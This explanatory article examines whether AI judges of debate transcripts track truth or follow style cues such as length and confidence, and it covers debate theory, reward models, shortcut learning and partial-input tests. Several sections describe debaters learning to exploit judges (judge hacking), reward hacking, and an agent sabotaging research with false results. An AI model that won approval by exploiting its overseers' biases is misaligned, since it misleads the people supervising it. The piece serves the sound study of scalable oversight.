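# Do AI judges learn to track the truth or to follow style in argument transcripts?

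## What AI judges read, and what tracking the truth means

An AI judge is a language model that reads other models' arguments about a question and decides which answer is correct. It reads a transcript containing the question, one or more answers, and arguments or critiques about them. Developers use these judges for tasks that have no answer key, and can use the verdicts to train other models. If the judge responds to length or confidence instead of the argument, those models learn to write at length and sound confident. This problem is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor, human or machine, can check a stronger system's work.

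In an invented transcript, two models argue about whether 91 is a prime number. One says yes: "91 is without any doubt prime. It is odd, so 2 does not divide it. Its digits add up to 10, so 3 does not divide it. It ends in neither 0 nor 5, so 5 does not divide it. Every standard check agrees, and no serious mathematician would dispute the result." The other says no, and its whole argument is "7 × 13 = 91."

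The short answer is right, and a judge that does the multiplication picks it. If the judge instead favours the longer, more confident side, it picks the wrong answer and may well cite the three divisibility checks, which are correct but insufficient, as its reason.

Favouring style is only one way to get this transcript wrong. A judge might already believe that 91 is prime and keep that belief whatever the debaters write. Or it might weigh both sides fairly but get the multiplication wrong, and so miss the error in the longer case. All three judges reach the same wrong verdict, but their faults need different remedies. Swapping the lengths of the two speeches would change the verdict of the judge that follows style, but should not change the other two verdicts. Deleting both speeches would not change the verdict of the judge with the prior belief.

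### The original debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of training models through judged arguments. It started from the premise that a person who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it once somebody points it out. In the proposed game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. OpenAI's plain-language summary, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the agents to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

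Their running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters narrow the dispute to a point the judge can settle, so the judge does not have to consider everything about Alaska and Bali.

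All of this rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. It can handle the class of problems called NP, whose solutions are easy to check, when it judges answers directly, and PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, when it judges debates between perfect players. But the judge in this theorem always carries out its check correctly, and its verdict does not depend on how long the speeches are.

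The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a machine as the judge. An image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, which an honest and a dishonest player took turns revealing. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the players chose the pixels and had each committed to a digit in advance. Pixels have no writing style, so the result is little evidence on whether judges follow style. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, which shows that a liar can find a judge's weak spots.

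When a debate is conducted in words, the central claim requires a lot of the judge. If one debater says that 91 is prime, the other can reply "7 × 13 = 91", which is about as easy as a refutation can be, but the reply wins only if the judge gives it more weight than a paragraph of assurance.

### Debate, consultancy and critique

Later experiments usually assign each debater a side. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about short stories that the judge could not read. One debater defended the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. The judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations.

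For comparison, they devised consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is correct half of the time. Human judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a model can learn to sound truthful without being so. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge. However, forcing the consultant to lie half of the time makes the baseline look bad. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, instead use open consultancy, in which the model defends the answer it produced itself.

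The answer-plus-critique protocol falls between these two. One model proposes an answer, a critic comments on it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Critics can also mislead. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics for code and found that the critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

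Each protocol exposes a judge to different cues. In a debate, the judge can compare the length and order of two texts. In consultancy, the judge sees only one text, so its tone and the judge's tendency to agree are the greater risks. With a critique, much depends on whether the judge checks an objection or rejects the answer without checking it.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, some procedure gives each output a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The algorithm uses only the score, so these outputs become more common whether they scored well for good reasons or bad ones.

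In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. The judge runs eight times on each transcript, and each debater's reward is the share of verdicts in their favour. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses the judge's confidence in a debater's side as that debater's reward.

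Kenton and colleagues use the answer keys to mathematics problems to measure the outcome of debate training, but not in the training itself. This imitates tasks such as open-ended research, which have no answer key; if they had one, developers would train on it directly. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* explains that debate here is a training procedure that updates the debaters and normally leaves the judge fixed. The debaters therefore get many attempts to persuade the same judge and may learn to win its approval without being correct, which researchers call judge hacking.

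A judge does more damage here by endorsing a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues observe that the first mistake teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward the model had earned.

### Prompted judges, trained judges and their labels

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that receives the transcript and instructions for deciding. It has no training for the job, so it keeps whatever habits it learned in earlier training. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, used this way, agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right in only half of the cases. They responded by training the judge on labelled transcripts.

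The label used to train a judge can be the correct answer. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained a judge to predict the right answer to reading questions from the debaters' arguments. Researchers can only do this with questions whose answers they already know, and they have to hope that the skill carries over to questions whose answers they don't. Irving and colleagues kept their digit classifier fixed for a related reason. Training it together with the players would have assumed knowledge of the truth, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge.

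Arnesen and colleagues used human verdicts from earlier debate and consultancy experiments as labels. A judge trained on these labels learns to predict what people decided, even when they were wrong.

Most common of all are preferences, which record which of two responses somebody liked better. They are the usual training data for reward models, which give each response a numerical score *r*. Training fits the scores to the formula

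P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)),

by raising the probability that the model gives to the preferred response in each pair. Truth enters only so far as people happened to prefer it. Length enters too: Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite a count in which the longer response was the preferred one in 56 to 63% of pairs across open datasets.

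The same model can match human preferences and identify correct answers at different rates. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects results in which GPT-4o matched human preferences in 67.1% of pairs but picked the correct response in only 57.6% of pairs with a checkable answer. The larger of the paper's own judges matched preferences in 66.3% of pairs and picked the correct response in 72.9%. It was trained on pairs of responses to mathematics problems, where the rejected response had reached a wrong answer, and to chat requests, where the rejected response answered a deliberately garbled version of the request.

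Training can reward a judge for following cues such as speech length, even when every label is correct. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant method for training judges that write out their reasoning. The judge gets a reward when its final verdict matches the label, and every word of the reasoning gets the same credit. A judge that correctly answers that 91 is not prime therefore gets the same reward whether it multiplied 7 by 13 or preferred the shorter speech.

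### Two tests for tracking the truth

A style cue is a feature of a transcript, such as length, tone or order, that can change while the claims, evidence and reasoning stay the same. A judge tracks the truth if its verdict changes when the correctness or support of a claim changes, but not when only the style changes. The phrase echoes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if their belief is sensitive to whether it is true.

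We can use the transcript about 91 for both tests in the definition. For the style test, we shorten the first speech to "2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91, so it is prime" and expand the other model's one multiplication into a confident paragraph. The verdict should still be "not prime". For the truth test, we change 91 to 97 throughout the original transcript and correct the digit sum. The long speech is now right, since 97 is prime, and "7 × 13 = 97" is false, so the verdict should change to "prime". A judge that favors the longer speech fails both tests because it changes its verdict when only the style has changed and keeps it when the truth has changed.

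Both tests are older than AI judges. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted them from software testing to language models in general, calling them the invariance test and the directional expectation test. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) states the same two requirements in causal terms. It separates attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality, from spurious ones, such as length and formatting. Given the question and the quality attributes, the true reward does not depend on the spurious ones.

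*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) sets a slightly looser standard. It attaches irrelevant labels to answers, such as the author's supposed gender or education, and counts a judge as faithful if the label doesn't change its verdict or if its explanation attributes the change to the label. The second option is of little use in training, because the reward reflects the changed verdict but not the explanation.

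These tests can be hard to apply. Writing out a multiplication makes a speech longer but also easier to check, so a careless edit for length can also change the support. And a judge that cannot see the underlying facts can track only the support it receives. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the judges' errors in human debates to mistakes by the honest debater, such as leaving out important evidence. These errors don't show that the judges were following style.

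### Why overall accuracy hides the difference

Evaluations often report a judge's overall accuracy, the share of items it decides correctly. Suppose the longer side is right in 70 of 100 transcripts. A judge that always picks the longer side then scores 70%, the same as a judge that ignores length and gets 70 transcripts right by evaluating the arguments.

Splitting the items separates them. An item is cue-aligned if the cue favours the true side, as in the transcript about 97, and cue-conflicting if it favours the false side, as in the one about 91. If *p* is the share of cue-aligned items, then

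overall accuracy = *p* × (cue-aligned accuracy) + (1 − *p*) × (cue-conflicting accuracy).

The judge that follows length scores 100% on the aligned items and 0% on the conflicting ones, while the other scores 70% on both. If debaters learn to write long defences of false answers and *p* falls to 0.3, the first judge's overall accuracy drops to 30%. The second judge's stays at 70%, provided the new arguments are no harder to evaluate.

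*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for reward models built around this split. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a short, correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the statement false and lowered the score by 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct statement.

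The benchmark has three versions of each correct and incorrect response: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Liu and colleagues pair every correct version with every incorrect one and sort the nine pairings by whether style favours the correct response, neither, or the incorrect one. Wang and colleagues used the benchmark to compare an ordinary reward model with one they had retrained on reweighted data to reduce its reliance on style. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

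| Reward model | Cue-aligned | Same style | Cue-conflicting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

The gap between aligned and conflicting items is 45 points for the ordinary model and 17 for the retrained one, even though the two score about the same in the last column. Their scores in the same-style column also barely differ, which suggests that retraining made the model less dependent on style without making it any better at telling right from wrong.

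Cue-conflicting accuracy can also mislead on its own, because a judge that always picked the shorter, plainer response would score perfectly. A judge has to do well on both kinds of item. The meaning of the score also depends on how the right side is chosen. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a conflicting set of 1,000 pairs from human votes, keeping cases where one response was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted, but people preferred the other. A high score on that set means that a judge agrees with people when style favors the other response, but it doesn't show whether those people were right.

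## Theory: why correct labels can still teach a judge style

Even with correct labels, training only pushes a judge to predict which side is right. Any feature of a transcript that helps with this prediction lowers the training error, even if it has nothing to do with the argument.

### Two signals and a perfect answer key

Suppose a judge learns from debates in which each side is equally likely to be right, and every label correctly names the right side. The judge gets two signals from each transcript. Its reading of the arguments, the content signal, favours the true side in 70% of debates. Length favours the true side in 80%, perhaps because the debaters who wrote the training transcripts found more to say for true answers. Given the truth, the two signals are independent, so length is no more likely to mislead when the content signal is wrong than when it is right. In 100 debates the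 signals then combine like this:

| Side favoured by content | Side favoured by length | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 56 |
| False | True | 24 |
| True | False | 14 |
| False | False | 6 |

The two signals conflict in 38 debates, and the longer side is right in 24 of them. The most accurate judge therefore follows length whenever the signals conflict. It also picks the longer side when they agree, so it picks the longer side every time and scores 80%.

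Bayes' rule gives the same result. The best judge adds up the log-odds of its signals, where a signal that is right with probability *p* has log-odds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

log-odds that side A is right = ±ln(0.7/0.3) ± ln(0.8/0.2) = ±0.85 ± 1.39,

with a plus sign for each signal that favours A. The length term is larger, so it always sets the sign of the sum. Content only changes the judge's confidence in the longer side, which is 90% when the content signal agrees and 63% when it doesn't. No other rule for turning these two signals into a verdict is more accurate, so more debates of the same kind would not cure the habit, and there are no wrong labels to correct.

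### What happens when the debaters adapt

Suppose each debater's reward is the judge's confidence in its side, as in the self-play experiments of Arnesen and colleagues. When the content signal favours the true answer, a debater defending the false one receives 0.10 if its speech is the shorter one and 0.63 if it is the longer one. When the content signal favours the false answer, those rewards are 0.37 and 0.90. Giving the longer speech raises the reward by 0.53 in both cases, and a debater defending the truth gains the same amount. Both sides therefore write as much as the rules allow, until length carries no information about who is right.

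The judge that follows length now scores 50%, while a judge that uses only the content signal still scores 70%. The first judge is also overconfident. When the signals agree, it still assigns a 90% probability to the side it picks, but that side is right in only 70% of those debates.

Retraining the judge on the new debates repairs this. Length now favours the true side half of the time, so its log-odds are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and content decides every verdict. Accuracy returns to 70% but not to 80%, because the extra ten points came from length's correlation with the truth, which no longer exists. Retraining requires new debates with known answers, and the next judge may learn another cue, such as the number of quotations, which the debaters could then exploit. Some experiments retrain judges as the debaters adapt, which researchers call on-policy judge training. *Quantilized debate and consultancy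 in image environments 2* compares such judges with frozen ones.

Real arguments vary in how easy they are to assess, which the example ignores, and a judge may know which ones it can assess well. Suppose that the content signal is right in 85% of easy debates and 55% of hard ones, and that half of the debates are easy. Its average is still 70%. The best judge now follows content in the easy debates and length in the hard ones, and is right 82.5% of the time. When length stops being informative, this judge's accuracy falls to 67.5%, only 2.5 points below that of a judge that uses content alone. But on the hard questions, which are the ones people want debate for, its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

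### Shortcut learning

The length-following judge has learned a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard tests and fails when conditions change. One of the paper's examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. Although the scans were labelled correctly, the network had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal marker on the scans. This helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others.

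A test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut still correlates with the correct label there. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend testing on data where the shortcut and the intended feature predict different labels. For the judge above, this means testing on cue-conflicting debates, where style favors the wrong answer.

The calculation assumed that length was the better predictor, but a neural network may rely on a shortcut even when it is the worse one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) trains networks on artificial data in which how well a feature predicts the label varies independently of how easily a network can extract it. Linear models mostly used the better predictor, but adding a single hidden layer biased the networks towards the feature that was easier to extract. Comparing the lengths of two speeches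 is much easier than checking a proof, so a judge might learn to rely on length even where careful reading would be more accurate.

In an extreme case, *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) changed one pixel in every training image, using the same position and colour for all images of a class. The labels stayed correct and the images looked the same to a person. Networks trained on these images did little better on normal images than untrained networks. The pixel was enough to classify the training images, so training did little to make the networks learn about the objects.

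These experiments used image classifiers trained on one narrow task. A language model can already follow many arguments before it is trained as a judge, which may make it easier for the model to learn to judge by content. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how strongly such judges rely on shortcuts.

### When style is legitimate evidence

On the original debates, the judge that follows length is the most accurate judge possible, and one that ignored length would make ten more mistakes in every hundred. The judge that follows length fails the style test for truth-tracking, but it is the better choice for someone who only wants to know who is right in a fixed collection of old transcripts.

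The same goes for confidence. A speaker is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence are true. If a calibrated debater is 80% sure of an answer and the judge's own reading is right only 70% of the time, the judge should give the debater's confidence more weight than its own reading. People often rely on experts this way, and it would be odd to call that a bias.

Language models are poorly calibrated when they debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) had models estimate their chances of winning, including in debates against copies of themselves. The models' estimates were too high even in those debates, where the chance of winning is exactly 50%. The usual reward doesn't encourage calibration either, since a debater is rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues compare Bob, the critic in their experiment, to a highly motivated defence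 attorney who argues as strongly as possible against Alice's solution whether or not it is correct. Bob's tone therefore doesn't help a judge tell whether the solution is correct, but a specific flaw he points out still does, because such flaws are easier to find in a solution that has them.

Confidence that the debater does not state may be more useful. *The Confident Liar* (2026) measured it from the probabilities that models gave to the words they wrote in debates between a Constructor and an Auditor. For the Constructor, this measure separated seriously flawed reasoning from the rest with an AUROC of 0.804, which means it correctly ranked about 80% of pairs containing one flawed and one sound piece of reasoning. For the Auditor, the figure was 0.634, where 0.5 is chance. A language model labelled the flawed reasoning, so these figures measure agreement with another judge, not with an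 answer key. If developers rewarded debaters for high probabilities, training would raise those too.

Length could survive as evidence if weak positions were costly to elaborate. The economist Michael Spence made this point about education in the 1970s: a degree can show an employer that a worker is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that it is harder for less able workers to get. Let *g* be the reward a debater gains by writing the longer speech, *k*_T the cost of writing it for the true side, and *k*_F the cost for the false side. Length stays informative if

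*k*_T < *g* < *k*_F,

because then only the true side finds the longer speech worth writing. For a language model, extra words are cheap and cost about the same on both sides. A flat penalty per word raises *k*_T and *k*_F together, so it shortens the speeches without making length informative again.

Adding detail can be riskier for a debater defending a false answer than for one defending a true answer, if an opponent attacks false details and the judge notices. Say a debater supports a false answer with ten false details, each with a 10% chance of being refuted to the judge's satisfaction. If the chances are independent, all ten survive with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the judge never checks, all ten survive. The added risk exists here only because the judge reads the content, so the judge can use length as evidence alongside reading but not as a substitute for it. A debater can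 also pad its case with true but irrelevant details, like the divisibility checks in the debate about 91.

Trusting a reliable source involves the same trade-off. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people answered exam questions with a language model's help and did better than either people or the model did alone. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. If they had succeeded by cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have gone with better answers. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works while the model is usually right, but it gives no protection when the model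 is wrong and the person can't tell, which is when oversight is needed.

A cue can remain evidence of the truth even after debaters are optimised to persuade the judge, if they cannot change the cue or if faking it hurts a debater on the false side more than it helps. Length and stated confidence usually meet neither condition.

### Random and systematic errors

Two judges can make the same number of mistakes but have opposite effects on training. Suppose the first always works out who is right but reports the wrong winner in a random 20% of debates, while the second judges by length and is right in 80% of the training debates. Under the first judge, a debater with the true answer wins 80% of the time and a debater with a false answer wins 20% of the time, whatever they write. A debater can raise its reward only by defending true answers more often. The random errors make the reward noisier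 and training slower, but the noise averages out over many debates.

Against the second judge, a debater with a false answer can win by writing more. This judge's mistakes depend systematically on features of the transcript, and reinforcement learning finds such dependencies without anyone having to identify them first. Running the judge several times and averaging the results, as Kenton and colleagues do, removes the randomness of single runs but not a preference for length, which every run shares.

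Style is one source of systematic error, and a judge's prior beliefs are another, because a debater can learn which false answers the judge already finds plausible. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater played to a false intuition the judge held in 29% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, while rhetoric and style persuaded the judge in 8%. The third fault, missing a plausible error, is also systematic if a judge repeatedly misses the same kind of error, so a judge unaffected by style could still teach debaters to make errors of that kind.

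### What debate theory requires of the judge

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), explains where the judge's errors matter. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, an AI company uses an AI agent for its research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims: training has made the agent good at debate, being good at debate implies that the agent is mostly honest, the agent stays mostly honest while in use, and the company can tolerate the occasional remaining error.

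The second claim fails if debaters can win by exploiting the judge. The first claim would still hold for an agent that excels at debate because it writes long, confident speeches. A summary of the safety case therefore lists "good human input" as a requirement for debate, along with guarantees that training explores enough strategies and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the whole argument is "not strong with current techniques" and treat systematic human error as an open problem.

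Even an unbiased judge would face the separate problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into so many smaller ones that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but cannot find the flawed piece. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) have one debater break a problem into parts while the other estimates the probability that each part is true. They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent if the argument is stable, which roughly means that its conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

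*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also works with arguments split into parts. It shows that the problems such debates can solve efficiently depend on fractional block sensitivity, which is roughly the number of separate groups of inputs that would each flip the outcome if changed. Its limits on what debate can do apply when human judgement is a black box, accessible only through its answers to queries. In this model, a judge who checks an argument is identical to one who follows length if both return the same answers, so the results can't be used to tell which kind of judge one has.

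Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to account for mistaken judges. He argues that repeated sampling deals with noise but not with systematic error. He assumes that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. In his protocol, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may also change some of the human answers the argument relies on. To win, Alice needs an argument that still holds if a few of those answers are wrong.

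Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked in a comment how anyone could set ε. For many of the questions people would want to ask the human, there is no ground truth for counting errors. Length raises another problem, because ε depends on the distribution of questions and transcripts. In the worked example, the judge was wrong in 20% of debates before the debaters adapted and in 50% afterwards, so an error rate measured on the first set would have been too low for the second.

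### Whether juries help

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debate is open to exploitation whenever the judge makes systematic errors. The talk abstract *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) describes how debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Even if the judge is reliable on most questions, a debater who chooses which points to contest can move the dispute to those where the judge is unreliable. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, June 2026) returns to this problem. A related paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, *AI alignment is a human problem*, lists "biased and context-sensitive judgement" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, alongside others such as limited attention and limited expertise.

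His partial remedy is a jury of human judges. The reasoning goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If seven jurors are each right with probability 0.7 and their errors are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time. But if a debater finds a weakness that all seven share, and each is now right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only 29% of the time, less often than a single juror. Voudouris also warns that combining votes can amplify a bias the jurors share.

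A jury therefore needs members who make different mistakes, and a second AI model may make many of the same mistakes as the first. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, with those of small human panels on questions relevant to AI oversight. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a human panel's errors and a model's.

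Panel members can easily lose that independence. Human panels working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Panels whose members saw three candidate answers suggested by Sonnet were right on 20.6%. Shi and colleagues had no record of random assignment, so differences between the participants may explain part of the drop. The result is still a reason for caution in debate, where all the jurors read the same two speeches.

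Better ways of combining scores help against a few bad judges. *RoPoLL* proves that when a panel of language models averages its scores, a single corrupted judge can distort the result without limit. It replaces the average with an estimate that tolerates corruption in up to half of the panel. This method can't correct a preference for longer speeches that most of the panel shares, because the judges without that preference would be the outliers.

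## Tests that hide the argument and keep the surface

In a partial-input test, researchers hide the part of the input that should decide the label and measure how well a model can predict the label from the rest. If the model does much better than chance, something other than the argument predicts the label. For example, if a judge always picks the longer speech, a program that only counts words can reproduce its verdicts.

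Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the test in four steps. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model on the cut training examples, and score it on the cut test examples. For debates, they might keep only the word counts of the two speeches. Chance is the score from always giving the most common label, so if the first speaker is right in 60% of debates, chance is 60%. On a small test set, luck alone can move a score well away from chance. On 400 evenly balanced debates, a model that guesses will score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time.

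A quicker version skips the training and gives the cut-down input to an existing judge. This measures how that judge behaves, whereas training a new model measures how well surface features in the data predict the correct answer. The drawback is that the cut-down input is unlike anything the judge normally reads.

### Origins in language inference

The test became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

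Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses, and their habits hinted at the labels without making any label wrong. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping. To write a hypothesis that might be true, they often added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick", which made the sentence longer.

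Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same hypothesis-only test on ten datasets. Their model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them and no better on the other four. On one of the six, it scored 86.6% without the premises, while the best published model that used them had scored 80.6%.

Hypotheses written by language models show similar patterns. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses performed much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI. This suggests that different models' hypotheses contain similar clues to the label, which matters for debate because models write most of the transcripts.

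### Niven and Kao on argument comprehension

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, applied the test to arguments. Each item in their task has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The other is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

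Niven and Kao trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on 1,210 of these items. The best of 20 runs scored 77%, close to the 79.8% average for people untrained in the task. This surprised them, because nobody had given BERT the background knowledge about search engines and monopolies that the task seems to require.

When they looked at the items BERT found easy, they saw that it was using individual words in the warrants, above all "not". They describe a cue with two numbers. Coverage is the share of items in which the cue appears in only one of the two warrants, and productivity is how often that warrant is the correct one. Over the whole dataset, "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Someone who picked the warrant with "not" and guessed on the remaining items would therefore score

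0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.57.

That is well short of 77%, and in the test set the productivity of "not" was only 52%. BERT must have combined many cues.

The partial-input test supports this. BERT's best run scored 71% when it read only the two warrants. Niven and Kao added the four points it gained from seeing the reason and the two from seeing the claim, reached 77%, and concluded that cues explain the whole score. This sum is a weak argument because it compares only the best runs, and the median run did worse with the reason than without it.

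Their mirrored dataset is much better evidence. They added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which in the Google example became "Google is a harmful monopoly". The reason and the two warrants stayed the same, but the other warrant was now correct. A model that uses only the warrants gives the same answer to both versions and gets one of them right, so it scores 50% whatever cues it has learned. BERT also had access to the claim, but it still scored about 50%. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

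| What BERT read | Original, median | Original, best | Mirrored, median | Mirrored, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 |

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their results are consistent with this, but BERT is a small model, trained here on about a thousand examples, and today's AI judges are far more capable. The mirroring method is still useful for testing them. Changing 91 to 97 in the debate about primes uses the same method.

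Balancing one kind of cue can leave others in place. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on negated items, its accuracy rose above chance again. They attribute this to patterns linking words in the claims to words in the warrants.

### Predicting the winner from length

Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, used 11,650 pairs of short arguments from online debates. Both arguments in a pair defended the same position, and annotators had chosen the more convincing one. Picking the longer argument matched their choice 77.3% of the time. A classifier with a large set of hand-designed features reached 78.1%, and its accuracy across topics had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy of picking by length. The best model scored 82.5%, even though it ignored word order.

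The annotators may have had good reasons for their choices. When researchers asked them to explain, most said that the winning argument had more facts, more detail or better reasons, all of which add length. But they judged how convincing the arguments were, so the result doesn't show whether the longer argument was more often correct.

Length also predicts which chatbot answers people prefer, though less well. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared three preference datasets with the reward models trained on them. The last column gives the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt.

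| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Length–reward correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions) | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (conversation) | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Length predicted the preferred answer least well in WebGPT, but the WebGPT reward model followed length most closely. Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models learn little from most training pairs and rely heavily on a few easy ones, where the longer answer usually wins. When their reward models made confident errors, they nearly always favoured the longer answer.

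They also tried a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Models trained on it beat their starting models in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained on the ordinary rewards. However, language models picked the winners, and they may favour length too. The training also did more than lengthen the answers, since picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons.

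More recently, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) also found a link between length and approval. Length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other measured feature, after accounting for the prompt, the model and the position of the answer. But when people later compared two answers from the same model, a formula based on all the measured features predicted the preferred one in only 54.8% of pairs.

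Longer answers can instead be the worse ones when the label is factual accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers containing made-up claims tended to be longer, and that checking length alone often detected them as well as purpose-built methods did. A language model supplied the accuracy labels, so they may reflect that model's biases. If the pattern is real, a judge that learned from preferences to favour long answers would favour false ones in such data.

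### Give-aways in data for training judges

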